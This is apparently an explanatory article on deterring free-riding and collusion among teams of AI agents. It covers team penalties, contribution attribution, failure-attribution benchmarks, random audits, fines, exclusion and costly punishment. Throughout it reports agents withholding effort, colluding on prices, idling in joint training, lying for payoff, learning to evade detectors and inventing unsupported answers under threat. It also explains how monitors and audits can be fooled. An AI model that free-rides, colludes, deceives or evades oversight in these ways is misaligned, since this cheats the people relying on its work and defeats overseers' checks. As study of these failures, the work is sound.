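The agents must believe the penalty will be enforced. If a round ends with 96 tokens in the pot, all four would rather share them than lose them, so the threat works only if someone else can withhold the pot. Nobody contributing is also an equilibrium, because an agent that expects a teammate to hold back would lose any tokens it contributed for nothing.

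A variation keeps the output within the team by fining every member except one, chosen at random, who receives the fines. This can work on members who dislike risk, but it would not deter a model trained to maximise its average reward, because the fines and windfalls would cancel out on average.

Team penalties also punish honest agents for accidents. Suppose all four agents contribute their 20 tokens, but each agent's work independently fails 5% of the time. All four succeed in 81% of rounds, so each agent receives 26.1 tokens on average, compared with 30.4 if they simply shared the pot. Contributing is still better than keeping 20 tokens. In a team of ten with the same multiplier of 1.6, all succeed in only 60% of rounds. The average payment drops to 19.2 tokens, so each agent does better by keeping its 20.

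Forgiving a single failure doesn't help, because a free-rider can use the one missing contribution allowed for accidents. If the outsider lets the ten agents share the pot as long as no more than one contribution is missing, a contributor earns 28.2 on average, but an agent that free-rides while the others work earns 38.2.

### A team penalty for language models

Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, used a team penalty to train language models. In their system, MAC-SPGG, the agents work on a question one after another. Each reads either the previous agent's output or all the earlier ones, and the last output counts as the team's result. Each agent's reward is:

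reward of i = (ρ / n) × C − cost of i's work − P (only if C is below B) + γ × (c_i / B) × C

C is the team's final score, B is the pass mark, and P is the penalty every agent receives if the team fails. The last term is a bonus that depends on c_i, the score of the agent's own output. The designer chooses ρ and γ, which set the size of the shared reward and the bonus.

Liang and colleagues prove that if ρ, γ and P are large enough, there is exactly one subgame perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent could do better at any point in the sequence by changing only its own strategy. In this equilibrium, every agent contributes and the team passes.

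This result is weaker than it seems, because the theorem requires ρ to be more than n times the cost of a small improvement at the highest level of quality. Even without a bonus or a penalty, an agent that raises the final score by one point therefore gets back more than the point cost it. In the four-agent game, this would mean multiplying the pot by more than 4 instead of 1.6, so no agent would have a reason to free-ride.

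Liang and colleagues also assume that a language model always produces something of value, so even a minimal-effort answer counts as a contribution. In the paper's first version, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the equilibrium depends on this assumption as well as on the reward. Finally, the bonus requires a score for each agent's own output, which the observer in Holmstrom's problem doesn't have.

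In experiments where three copies of Qwen3-8B worked together and each saw only the previous output, the mechanism raised their accuracy from 77% to 94% on school mathematics and from 71% to 78% on general knowledge. But one copy working alone got 89% to 92% of the mathematics questions right, so most of the gain on that task only made up for accuracy lost by working together.

The order of the agents also affected accuracy. When the smallest of three different models went last, accuracy in mathematics was only 61% to 72%. That model probably couldn't do better, and a team penalty would have punished all three agents for its weakness. The researchers measured scores instead of effort, so the results don't show whether any agent was free-riding before the training.

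### Telling two agents apart

An operator can avoid punishing the whole team if different agents' deviations affect the results in different ways. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) studies groups that interact repeatedly and see only imperfect signs of what each member did. One of its conditions, pairwise identifiability, requires that for any two agents, no mixture of deviations by one produces the same pattern of results as a mixture of deviations by the other.

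Suppose one agent writes code and another tests it. The code for a new feature has a fault 20% of the time, or 40% if the coder slacks. The tester finds 75% of the faults, or 25% if it slacks, and users find the rest.

| | No fault | Tester finds a fault | Users find a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Only the coder slacks | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Only the tester slacks | 80% | 5% | 15% |

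If the operator sees only the users' complaints, it can't tell which of the two agents is slacking. A coder that always slacks causes complaints about 10% of features, and so does a tester that slacks half the time. The operator can tell from the test results, because the tester finds more faults than usual when the coder slacks and fewer when the tester itself does.

The operator can now make one agent pay the other instead of destroying output. Suppose the coder pays the tester 10 tokens for each fault the tester finds, and the tester pays the coder 10 for each fault that users find. A coder who slacks loses an extra 1 token per feature on average, and a tester who slacks loses an extra 2. Each does better by working if slacking saves it less than that. A coder who works honestly still loses 1 token per feature, which the operator can offset with a fixed payment from the tester.

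The tester profits from every fault it reports, so a program has to confirm that the faults are real. Difficult features can also double the number of faults even when the coder works hard, so the operator needs to know how many faults honest work normally produces on tasks of similar difficulty. It may not know this for a new kind of task.

### Measuring what each agent adds

Another approach is to estimate how much of the result each agent produced. The simplest measure is leave-one-out, which is the value of the team's result minus the value it would have without that agent. This measure can badly underestimate the contributions of agents that could replace one another.

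Suppose a task worth 1 succeeds if the team has agent C and at least one of A and B. Without C the team fails, so C's leave-one-out value is 1. The team still succeeds if only A or only B is missing, so each of them has a value of 0. An operator who removed both as free-riders would be left with a team that can't do the task.

The Shapley value avoids this by averaging each agent's added value over all the orders in which the agents could join the team. Three agents can join in six orders. C completes the team whenever it joins second or third, which happens in four of the six. A completes it only in the order C, A, B, and B only in the order C, B, A. C therefore gets 2/3, and A and B get 1/6 each. The three values add up to 1, so they can serve as shares of a reward.

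But a positive Shapley value doesn't prove that an agent did any work. If B only copied A's output, B would still get 1/6, because the copy is as useful to C as the original. The copying also lowers A's value to 1/6, from the 1/2 it would get in a team with C alone.

The copier, B, keeps its 1/6 only if the operator checks which combinations of the finished outputs would have succeeded. If the operator instead reruns the task without A, B has nothing to copy and the team fails. B then adds nothing in any order, so its value is 0, and A and C get 1/2 each. Rerunning the task therefore catches free-riders that depend on another agent's work better, but it takes much more computation.

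Computing the Shapley value exactly for n agents requires the results of all 2ⁿ possible teams, which is 16 for four agents, 1,024 for ten and about a million for twenty. Leave-one-out needs only the original run and one more for each agent. An operator can estimate the Shapley value by randomly sampling the orders in which agents join the team. With 200 random orders, twenty agents would need at most 4,000 runs, and if each agent adds between 0 and 1 to the result, the typical error would be at most about 0.035. An error of that size is small enough to recognise C in the example above, but in a team of twenty where an equal share is 0.05, the estimate could hardly separate a free-rider from a worker.

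Language models also make this harder, because the same team can succeed on one run and fail on the next. The operator would have to repeat each run several times, or risk mistaking luck for contribution. Credibility scoring has the same problem, because it relies on an estimate of what each agent contributed.

### Agents that go idle in training

Agents can also learn to free-ride during joint training. If two agents get the same reward whenever their joint answer is right, and one can find the answer alone, the other gets the same reward even if it does nothing. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) reports this behavior in a pair where one agent plans and monitors the work and the other carries it out. One agent came to dominate while the other contributed little, so the pair worked much like a single agent.

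The paper's remedy includes measuring how much each agent's turns influence what follows. This is easier to use in training than a full Shapley value because trainers don't have to run every possible team. But an agent can have a large influence by sending its teammate in the wrong direction, and almost none when it correctly confirms a good plan. Developers who reward influence alone could therefore train idle agents to interfere.

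### Reading the logs

When a team of agents fails, an engineer normally reads the logs to find out why. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models can do this instead. Their benchmark, Who&When, has 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. One system, Magentic-One, was built by hand, and an algorithm assembled the others for particular tasks.

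For each log, the researchers labelled the agent and step responsible for the decisive error, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This took three experts about 84 hours in total, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels.

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using OpenAI's GPT-4o to find mistakes in the logs. The model either read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. Reading the whole log at once was best for identifying the agent that made the mistake, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Going step by step was best for identifying the step where the mistake happened, but was right only 14.2% of the time. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods had close to 0% accuracy in identifying the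 step.

Later methods have done much better. The table compares results when the model doesn't know the right answer to the team's task.

| Logs | To identify | Random guess | Best of the three methods, 2025 | Best by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams built by an algorithm | Agent | 29% | 51% | 71% |
| Teams built by an algorithm | Step | 19% | 17% | 55% |
| Hand-built team | Agent | 12% | 53% | 72% |
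| Hand-built team | Step | 4% | 9% | 29% |

*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai et al., 2026) achieved the best results on the teams built by an algorithm. Its system turns the log into a graph that links each piece of work to later work that reused it and went wrong. A second agent starts from a suspicious piece of work and follows the links backwards. It moves the blame to an earlier agent only if it can confirm in the original log that the error came from that agent.

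Most of the improvement came from stronger models. Claude Opus 5 found the right step 46% of the time when it read the whole log, compared with 14% for GPT-4o. The graph added another 9 percentage points. The 72% for the hand-built team is less certain. It comes from CHIEF, an earlier method, running on DeepSeek-V3.2, but when Bakish and colleagues ran CHIEF on Opus 5, it found the right agent only 52% of the time.

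Finding the responsible agent can be inexpensive. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, repeatedly adapted a model with 9 billion parameters and the software around it to each other. The resulting system found the right agent in 68% of the hand-built team's logs and the right step in 29%. Running it on all of Who&When cost about $0.16.

Operators can also improve accuracy by recording more. The Who&When logs contain what each agent produced but not what it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) estimates that in at least 21% of the cases, nobody could reliably assign blame from such logs. It introduces TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failures with full inputs, settings and tool records. An agent that could search the complete logs found the agent at fault 66% of the time and the right step 30% of the time. Without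 the inputs and settings, it scored 54% and 17%. Letting it rerun the system from suspicious steps raised its accuracy on steps to 33%.

### Why an accurate score can mislead

A method that finds artificially inserted errors may still miss most natural ones. Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failures with a known cause, each made by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the run only if it then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple program to rank steps by their wording, and it found the inserted error 88.5% of the time. On TraceElephant's natural failures, the same method found the right step only 27.1% of the time, even after training on examples from that benchmark.

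In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found that such gaps arise partly because inserted errors leave clues unrelated to why the run failed. In one of the systems in Who&When Pro, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped right after the error, so a rule that picked the last step with any reasoning was correct 99.7% of the time. Models trained on these logs scored just as highly, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps. GPT-4.1, without such training, started at 58.8% and lost only about 4 points.

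Free-riding creates a different difficulty, because the fault is often something the agent left undone. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents that handled customer requests for an airline and a shop. They replayed 596 failed runs to look for an action that had made success impossible, and found one in only 11% of them. In most of the others, the agent had stopped before the job was done.

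By convention, the benchmark labels the point where such an agent gave up as the decisive step. This is usually the last step, so a rule that always picked the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on the sets where such failures were common. The benchmark tested single agents, but the same problem would arise in a team. If a tester skipped half its checks, its log may contain no wrong action, and an operator could find the fault only by knowing which checks it should have run.

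Blame also depends on each agent's job. Suppose a researcher invents a fact and a verifier fails to notice. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the researcher made the decisive error, because correcting it would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues would blame the verifier, because the team could still have recovered until the verifier missed the error. An operator who sanctioned only the verifier would let the researcher rely on others to correct its errors. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses this ambiguity with a benchmark of 289 failures for which experts could give more than one defensible answer.

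An accusation may name the right agent for the wrong reason. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o named the right agent in 60% of the hand-built team's logs but the right step in only 7%. An agent fined on such a judgment would learn little about what to change. With the best methods, more than a quarter of accusations still fall on the wrong agent.

Patterns over many failures are more reliable than judgments about a single failure. When Zhang and colleagues added up the results for the hand-built team, all three of their methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that caused the most failures. But that agent may have had the hardest job, so the count is more useful for deciding which agent to investigate than for deciding which to punish.

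None of these benchmarks tests agents that are trying to hide. They also include only failed runs, so they would miss a free-rider if its teammates did its work and the run succeeded. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control* still lists tools for tracing failures to particular agents among the research the foundation wants to fund.

### Duplicating a random share of the tasks

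An operator can make the agents' work comparable by secretly giving some tasks to a second agent as well. If it duplicates each task with a probability of 10%, an agent that shirks on one task has a 90% chance of going undetected. For an agent that shirks on ten tasks, that chance falls to 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the probability of catching it at least once is 65%. This probability rises to 88% for 20 tasks and 99% for 44. Duplication adds only about 10% to the cost, provided that duplicates cost as much as the originals.

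These figures assume that shirking always shows up when the operator compares the two outputs. If it shows up only 60% of the time, the chance of catching it over ten tasks drops from 65% to 46%. As with any sample check, the operator should choose which tasks to sample only after the first agent has finished them.

Honest agents will sometimes disagree too. Suppose the outputs of two honest agents conflict on 5% of duplicated tasks. If each agent does 100 tasks and the operator duplicates ten of them, an honest agent has a 40% chance of at least one conflict. If the operator waits for three conflicts before flagging an agent, it would flag only about 1% of honest agents, and would still catch 96% of agents that shirk on half their tasks, assuming shirking always causes a conflict.

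When two outputs conflict, the operator still has to find out which agent is at fault. The operator can ask a third agent or, better, use a trusted check. For example, if a second tester reports a fault that the first did not, the operator can run the code to see whether the fault is real. Two lazy testers might both report that the code is fine, so the operator should choose a second agent that is unlikely to shirk in the same way, and occasionally plant a known fault to test both.

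The second agent needs the same inputs as the first, which is another reason to keep complete logs. It should also work in a separate copy of the system, because duplicating a payment or an email could do harm. Some work is too open-ended to compare. For example, two agents could write different plans for the same product, and both plans could be reasonable.

Evidence that is too weak to justify a penalty can also help an operator decide whose tasks to duplicate. The operator could duplicate 10% of every agent's tasks, but 50% for an agent that is often identified in the logs as the cause of failures or whose estimated contribution is low. If that agent shirked on ten tasks, the probability of catching it at least once would rise to 99.9%. If it was honest, the extra checks would use some of the operator's computing time without harming the agent.

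## How large must a penalty be, and what counts as one for an AI agent?

A penalty deters free-riding if it costs an agent at least as much, on average, as the agent gains by free-riding. Let g be the gain from deviating, d the chance that a detector catches a deviant agent, f the chance that it wrongly accuses an honest one, and S the size of the penalty. If an honest agent earns H before penalties, the average earnings are:

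honest agent = H − f × S

deviant agent = H + g − d × S

Honesty therefore pays at least as well if:

(d − f) × S ≥ g

In the four-agent public goods game, an agent that keeps its tokens ends with 44 instead of 32, so its gain, g, is 12. If the detector catches 30% of free-riders and accuses 5% of honest agents, the penalty must be at least 12 / (0.30 − 0.05) = 48 tokens. At that level, honest agents and free-riders both end with 29.6 tokens on average.

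If the detector flags honest and deviant agents equally often, no penalty will deter deviation, however large. A poor detector also penalizes honest agents heavily. If it flagged 20% of them and 30% of free-riders, the penalty would have to be 120 tokens to deter free-riding. Honest agents would lose an average of 24 tokens a round to false accusations and end with 8, so they would do better to leave the group and keep their 20.

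The operator also has to be able to collect the penalty. A free-rider ends the round with 44 tokens, less than the 48 it would owe. If the operator took everything an accused agent had, free-riders would average 30.8 tokens and honest agents 30.4, so free-riders would still earn slightly more. To collect 48 tokens, the operator would need a deposit or a claim on the agent's later earnings.

The formula suggests that a large enough penalty can make up for rare checks, as the economist Gary Becker argued in 1968. But Gans and Holden (2026) show in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* that rare audits deter misconduct only if the evidence survives attempts to conceal it.

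### Exclusion from later rounds

An operator can also exclude a free-rider from all later rounds. The excluded agent keeps its 20 tokens each round instead of earning the 32 that members get when everyone contributes, so it loses 12 tokens a round. The size of the total penalty depends on the discount factor, which is how much a token in the next round is worth now. A discount factor of 0.9 could describe an agent with a 90% chance of still being in use after each round.

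With that discount factor, the future losses are worth:

12 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 12 × 9 = 108 tokens

A free-rider gains 12 tokens now and has a chance d of losing 108. If the detector never accuses honest agents, free-riding has no expected gain when 108 × d is at least 12, so catching the free-rider in one round out of nine, on average, is enough.

False accusations make exclusion less effective, because a place in the group is worth less to an agent that may lose it anyway. If the detector wrongly accused an honest agent in 5% of rounds, it would have to catch free-riders in about 21% of rounds instead of 11%. It would also exclude 64% of honest agents within 20 rounds, so permanent exclusion needs a very accurate detector or a right of appeal.

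Exclusion also deters less when an agent has little to lose in later rounds. With a discount factor of 0.5, the future losses are worth only 12 tokens, so the detector would have to catch every free-rider. An agent deleted after one task has no later rounds to lose. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, argues that the discount factor is partly a design choice, because an operator can give an agent a lasting account, a memory and a record that affects its later treatment. Su also derives the lowest discount factor at which an agent will keep working hard, but assumes that a single lapse always ends the arrangement and that honest work never does. With an imperfect detector, the discount factor would have to be higher.

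Excluding a free-rider does little harm to the others in the public goods game. If the multiplier stays at 1.6, the three remaining contributors still earn 32 tokens each. In a software team, excluding the only tester would stop the work until the operator found a replacement.

### What could change a model's behaviour

A fine deters the player in this theory because the player wants tokens. A language model may not want anything like that, so a fine may not deter it. According to Su, an incentive can change an agent's choice only by changing what the agent can do, what it gets or what it believes. Reducing a budget that the agent cannot spend would therefore have no effect. Su treats the model as fixed, but developers can also change it through training.

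A threat in a prompt changes only what the agent has read. It affects the agent's behavior only if the model works out that honesty now serves its assigned goal better, or if it imitates how people in its training text respond to threats.

A penalty in training works differently, because the developer runs the model on many tasks and adjusts it to make behaviour with a higher reward more likely. The deterrence condition applies most directly here, since training favours whatever earns more on average, even if the model has no information about the penalty. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes an experiment by Chica and colleagues in which pricing programs learned to collude by trial and error. Collusion almost disappeared when the researchers applied a large enough penalty to prices above the market average. Training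 can also teach a model to avoid the detector, because an agent that is harder to catch also earns a higher reward.

An operator can also reduce an agent's weight in decisions, as Ebrahimi and colleagues do with credibility scores, or restrict its access to tools, memory and messages. Either measure limits the harm a deviant agent can do, even if its behaviour stays the same. Losing access deters an agent only if it considers that loss when deciding what to do.

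Removal protects the group from one agent, but a replacement running the same model will probably behave the same way. In Yadav and colleagues' experiment, replacing one copy of o3 with another would have done little to stop the withholding. Removal is more useful if the operator switches to a different model, or if the developer loses business and retrains the model. Fines can also work through the owner, since a company that pays for its agent's misconduct has a reason to change the agent.

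### Threats and promises in prompts

Promising a model money seems to have little effect on its accuracy. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting zeros in a table. The models answered 68.6% correctly when the prompt promised $0.50 per correct answer, and 68.1% when it said there was no payment. Some models did better on particular tasks with the promise and others did worse, with no consistent pattern.

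Belotti and colleagues conclude that models always make the greatest effort their design allows. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found evidence against this in writing tasks, where quality can vary more. They first inferred the preferences of seven models by asking each to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. If a model's entry won, the sponsor would fund a particular outcome.

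Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake chose the text written for a preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, which is close to chance. When the prompt instead stressed the importance of performing well, they chose the resulting text over an ordinary one 76.8% of the time. The models could therefore write better, but promising a preferred outcome did not make them do so. These promises concerned the outside world, so a threat against the agent itself might work differently.

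*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) tested such threats on five older models, including GPT-4o. Threats of punishment and a promised reward of $1,000 raised the models' self-reported motivation but had mixed effects on their work. For every model except Llama 3.1, a threatened loss of money improved performance more than a promised gain. The clearest effect was that models did worse when told that the task was meaningless or that effort would make no difference. The threatened loss also made answers longer, and an operator could easily mistake length for effort.

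A threat can also change behaviour in the wrong direction. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna labelled people's occupations from short texts. When a text did not contain the answer, the correct response was that the occupation could not be determined. The model gave an unsupported occupation in 17.0% of such cases with an ordinary prompt, and in 25.7% when the prompt threatened to remove annotators for low accuracy. It used memorised facts about well-known people, which were almost always true, but the task was to report only what the text supported. Threatening agents for being inaccurate may therefore make them less likely to report that evidence is missing.

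### Penalties that enter the score

Penalties seem to work better when they change the result of a calculation the model is already making. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026), pairs of agents divided 100 tokens in proportion to how much each said the tokens were worth to it, so an agent could get more by exaggerating. An agent that misstated its value had 0, 80 or 250 points subtracted from its payoff. At 250 points, the penalty always exceeded the gain from lying, and the five reasoning models almost stopped lying.

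Llama 3.3 70B, the only model without built-in reasoning, barely responded. It lied in only about 10% of its runs, so it had less room to improve, but it kept lying even when lying clearly lowered its payoff. A penalty may therefore do little to deter a model that doesn't compare the consequences of its choices.

The same study included a six-agent public goods game, where the incentives mostly restated a goal the agents already had. These incentives had only about a third as much effect as instructions that forbade or permitted manipulation. Grok 4 contributed all its tokens when the instructions forbade manipulation, but kept 96% of them when the instructions allowed it. Before designing fines, an operator should check whether a plain instruction is enough.

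In a test with two models and 60 tasks, Su also found that motivational wording made no detectable difference. Giving the agents more resources raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. But this shows only that the resources made the tasks easier, so it is weak evidence that the agents would work harder to earn resources or avoid losing them.

### Penalties from a central institution

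A central institution can impose penalties that no single agent would want to use its own resources to impose. Idowu and colleagues examined which of the tools people use against cartels would work on AI agents. Fines could become lower rewards, and a ban from public contracts could become exclusion from a platform. They suggest that exclusion should escalate, first restricting an agent to low-value partners, then suspending it, and finally banning it permanently. Platforms could also lower an agent's trust score, which would reduce its future business.

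Regulators often offer leniency to the first cartel member that confesses, so that each member fears another will confess first. A platform could similarly spare the first agent that reports a scheme and supplies its logs. But if the reward for reporting is too high, agents could take turns colluding and confessing. A platform can also prevent collusion without punishing anyone by hiding agents' bids from one another, delaying information about competitors, or regularly bringing in new agents from outside any existing scheme.

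Idowu and colleagues warn that harsh penalties may discourage legitimate cooperation, because useful coordination can look like collusion. It can also be hard to decide which agent to penalize when a collusive pattern arises from several agents' behaviour and none of them proposed it.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested a central institution in a simulated market. Two agents acted as firms that each sold the same two products. In every round, each firm chose how much of each product to make, and a product's price fell as its total supply rose. The firms could not communicate, but they could still collude by specialising in different products so that each faced little competition.

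The institution used a governance graph, a published list of the statuses a firm can have and the events that move it from one to another. A firm could go from active to warned, fined and finally suspended, and could regain good standing by changing its behaviour. Two programs enforced the graph without relying on a language model's judgment. One looked for signs of collusion in the public sales figures, and the other applied the listed penalties and logged each one.

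Fines rose from 35% to 75% and then 100% of a firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. Suspension stopped a firm's production for several rounds. A firm earned a credit after two rounds of improved behaviour and could use it to lower its next fine by one level.

Escalating fines reduce how often the institution must catch collusion to deter it. Suppose that collusion raises a firm's profit in a round from $1,000 to $1,200, and that the detector never accuses honest firms. The fines would be $420, $900 and $1,200. To cancel the $200 gain, the institution would have to catch collusion 48% of the time at the lowest rate, 22% at the middle rate and 17% at the highest. False accusations would make higher fines or better detection necessary, but the deterrence condition that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use also leaves them out.

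They compared this institution with a market with no rules and one where the agents' prompts contained a ban on collusion. Each condition had 90 runs, with pairs of agents drawn from three models. The table shows the results, with collusion scored from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe).

| Condition | Average level of collusion | Runs with severe collusion | Average total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.1 | 50.0% | $79,829 |
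| Written ban | 3.0 | 44.4% | $76,711 |
| Enforced penalties | 1.8 | 5.6% | $66,815 |

The institution reduced collusion in all six combinations of models, while the written ban had no reliable effect and coincided with more collusion between two copies of GPT-5 Mini. This seems to conflict with Grok 4's obedience in the public goods game, possibly because keeping tokens obviously breaks the rules, whereas a firm may specialise in its more profitable product without recognising this as collusion.

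The results don't show how much of the improvement came from the fines. Firms under the institution also received a notice every round that listed what the institution was monitoring, gave their current status and explained how to recover. The notices were much more specific than the written ban, so they may have helped even without the fines. The fall in profits is also hard to interpret, because the fines caused part of it.

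The institution had to act in 81 of the 90 runs, so the penalties did not work as a pure deterrent either. It issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions. The firms seem to have adjusted after being penalized, and the first penalty took effect around the fifth round. The institution detected collusion using some of the same measures that the researchers used to score the results. Firms could therefore have learned to lower those measures while coordinating in some other way. A separate measure, such as the prices customers paid, would be a better test.

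### Returning under a new name

All these penalties are weaker if an agent can abandon its record by taking a new identity. Suppose a free-rider faces permanent exclusion from the public goods game but can return in the next round under a new name for 10 tokens. Even if the detector catches it every time, it earns 44 tokens and pays 10, leaving 34. This is more than the 32 an honest agent earns, so the threat of exclusion does not deter it.

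*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this problem for markets where agents build reputations. A good reputation brings more business, so an agent has more to lose by cheating. But customers also trust it with more money, so it has more to gain from cheating once and starting again. Reputation alone keeps the agent honest only if rebuilding it is slow or expensive enough.

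This is a practical problem on blockchains, where programs can hold and transfer money without a bank. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, provides public registries of agents' identities and reputations. Anyone can read an agent's history there, but its owner can often create another identity cheaply. Idowu and colleagues describe a related loophole, in which a developer slightly changes a penalized model and releases it as a new one. There is no agreed rule for how much a model must change before it counts as a different agent.

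One response is to treat every newcomer with suspicion. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) shows that a group can still cooperate if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established members. In the public goods game, newcomers might have to wait several rounds before joining, keeping their 20 tokens each round while they wait. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a detector that catches 30% of free-riders and makes no false accusations, a five-round wait would be enough to deter free-riding. But each honest newcomer would lose 12 tokens a round while it waited.

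An entry fee lets the group trust newcomers at once. With the same detector, the fee would have to be about 44 tokens if a returning agent paid it in the next round. Friedman and Resnick point out that fees keep out participants who expect to earn little from joining. They also discuss free names that cannot be replaced, so each participant gets only one. An organisation that runs all its own agents can easily do this by keeping a single record for each agent and model. On an open network, someone has to check who owns each agent, because a cryptographic signature can prove that two messages came from the same identity but not that the owner has no other identities.

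A refundable deposit would deal with both re-entry and the difficulty of collecting a fine. If each agent in the public goods game deposited 48 tokens, the operator could take the deposit from an accused agent and require a new one before it returned under any name. An honest agent would get its deposit back when it left, unless the detector had wrongly accused it. Gatta and colleagues note that deposits also make honest work more expensive, because they tie up money while the agent works, and that this can reduce an honest agent's effort.

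## Will AI agents report and punish one another?

A central institution can penalize only the conduct it detects, and some groups of agents have no such institution. Agents may therefore have to report or punish deviants themselves. An agent that punishes another usually loses something too. If it refuses to deal with a cheat, it loses a trading partner, and if it gathers evidence against a teammate, it has less time for its own work.

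Economists study costly punishment by adding a second stage to the public goods game. After seeing what everyone contributed, each player can spend tokens to punish others, and each token spent typically removes three from the target. In the four-agent game, the free-rider ends with 44 tokens and the three contributors with 24 each. The free-rider gained 12 tokens by not contributing, so it takes 4 punishment tokens to cancel the gain. If one contributor spends all 4, it ends with 20 tokens while the other two keep 24 each.

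Suppose this works and the free-rider contributes in the next round. Every contributor then earns 32 tokens instead of 24, so the punisher recovers the 4 it spent and gains 4 more. The other two contributors spent nothing on punishment and gain the full 8. Each contributor therefore does better if another one punishes, but if all three wait, nobody does. This is second-order free-riding, in which agents benefit from the cooperation that punishment brings but leave its cost to others.

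The problem gets worse as groups grow. In a group of 20 with the same multiplier, a free-rider gains 18.4 tokens, so cancelling the gain takes about 6 punishment tokens. Reforming the free-rider would bring the punisher only 1.6 tokens a round, so the punisher would need nearly four rounds to recover the tokens it spent.

### Punishment among people

People often punish free-riders even when they cannot benefit from doing so. In a 2002 experiment, the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter changed the groups every round, so punishers never met the same free-rider again and could not benefit if that person later contributed more. Many participants still paid to punish. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) takes a benchmark from this experiment and a later one by Herrmann and colleagues, in which punishment raised final-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2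 tokens out of 20. Herrmann and colleagues also found that people in some societies often punished high contributors, which weakened punishment's effect on contributions.

In 1986, the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed countering second-order free-riding by punishing those who do not punish. If a contributor that refuses to pay its third of the 4 punishment tokens is fined 3 tokens, it loses less by paying. But someone has to pay for that second punishment too, and so on without end. Axelrod avoided the regress by assuming that each agent is as ready to punish bystanders as cheats. In his simulations, cooperation became established under this rule and often collapsed without it. Galán and Izquierdo reran the model in 2005 and found that longer runs or slightly different settings could reverse the result.

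### Choosing whether to live under sanctions

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models would spend their own game tokens to enforce cooperation. It adapted a 2006 experiment with people by Gürerk and colleagues. Seven agents played 15 rounds, each choosing between two groups at the start of every round. Both groups played a public goods game with 20 tokens per agent and a multiplier of 1.6, but only one allowed sanctions. Members of that group each had another 20 tokens to keep or to spend on rewarding or punishing one another. Each token spent on a reward added 1 to the target's payoff, and each token spent on a punishment removed 3.

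The agents could not talk to one another. They saw what everyone had done in earlier rounds, but the labels identifying the agents changed every round, so no agent could build a reputation. The prompts included the rules but no goal.

If all seven agents join the group with sanctions and contribute everything, each ends a round with 52 tokens. If nobody contributes, each ends with 40. A lone free-rider among six full contributors gains about 15 tokens, but it would lose 18 if each of the others spent one token to punish it. An agent that punishes alone has to spend six tokens to impose the same loss.

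| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Gave 5 tokens or fewer | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 2006 | 18.3 | 93% by the end | Near 0% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | Over 99% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 |
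| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |

The four conventional models contributed 69% to 94% of their tokens, while the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, contributed 27% to 63%. But only some of the reasoning models became free-riders. Groups of o1-mini drifted towards giving nothing, while o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini swung between cooperation and defection. The other two versions of o3-mini gave about half their tokens whatever happened, which looks more like a fixed pattern than exploitation. The figures for o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini come from one run each, compared with five for the other models.

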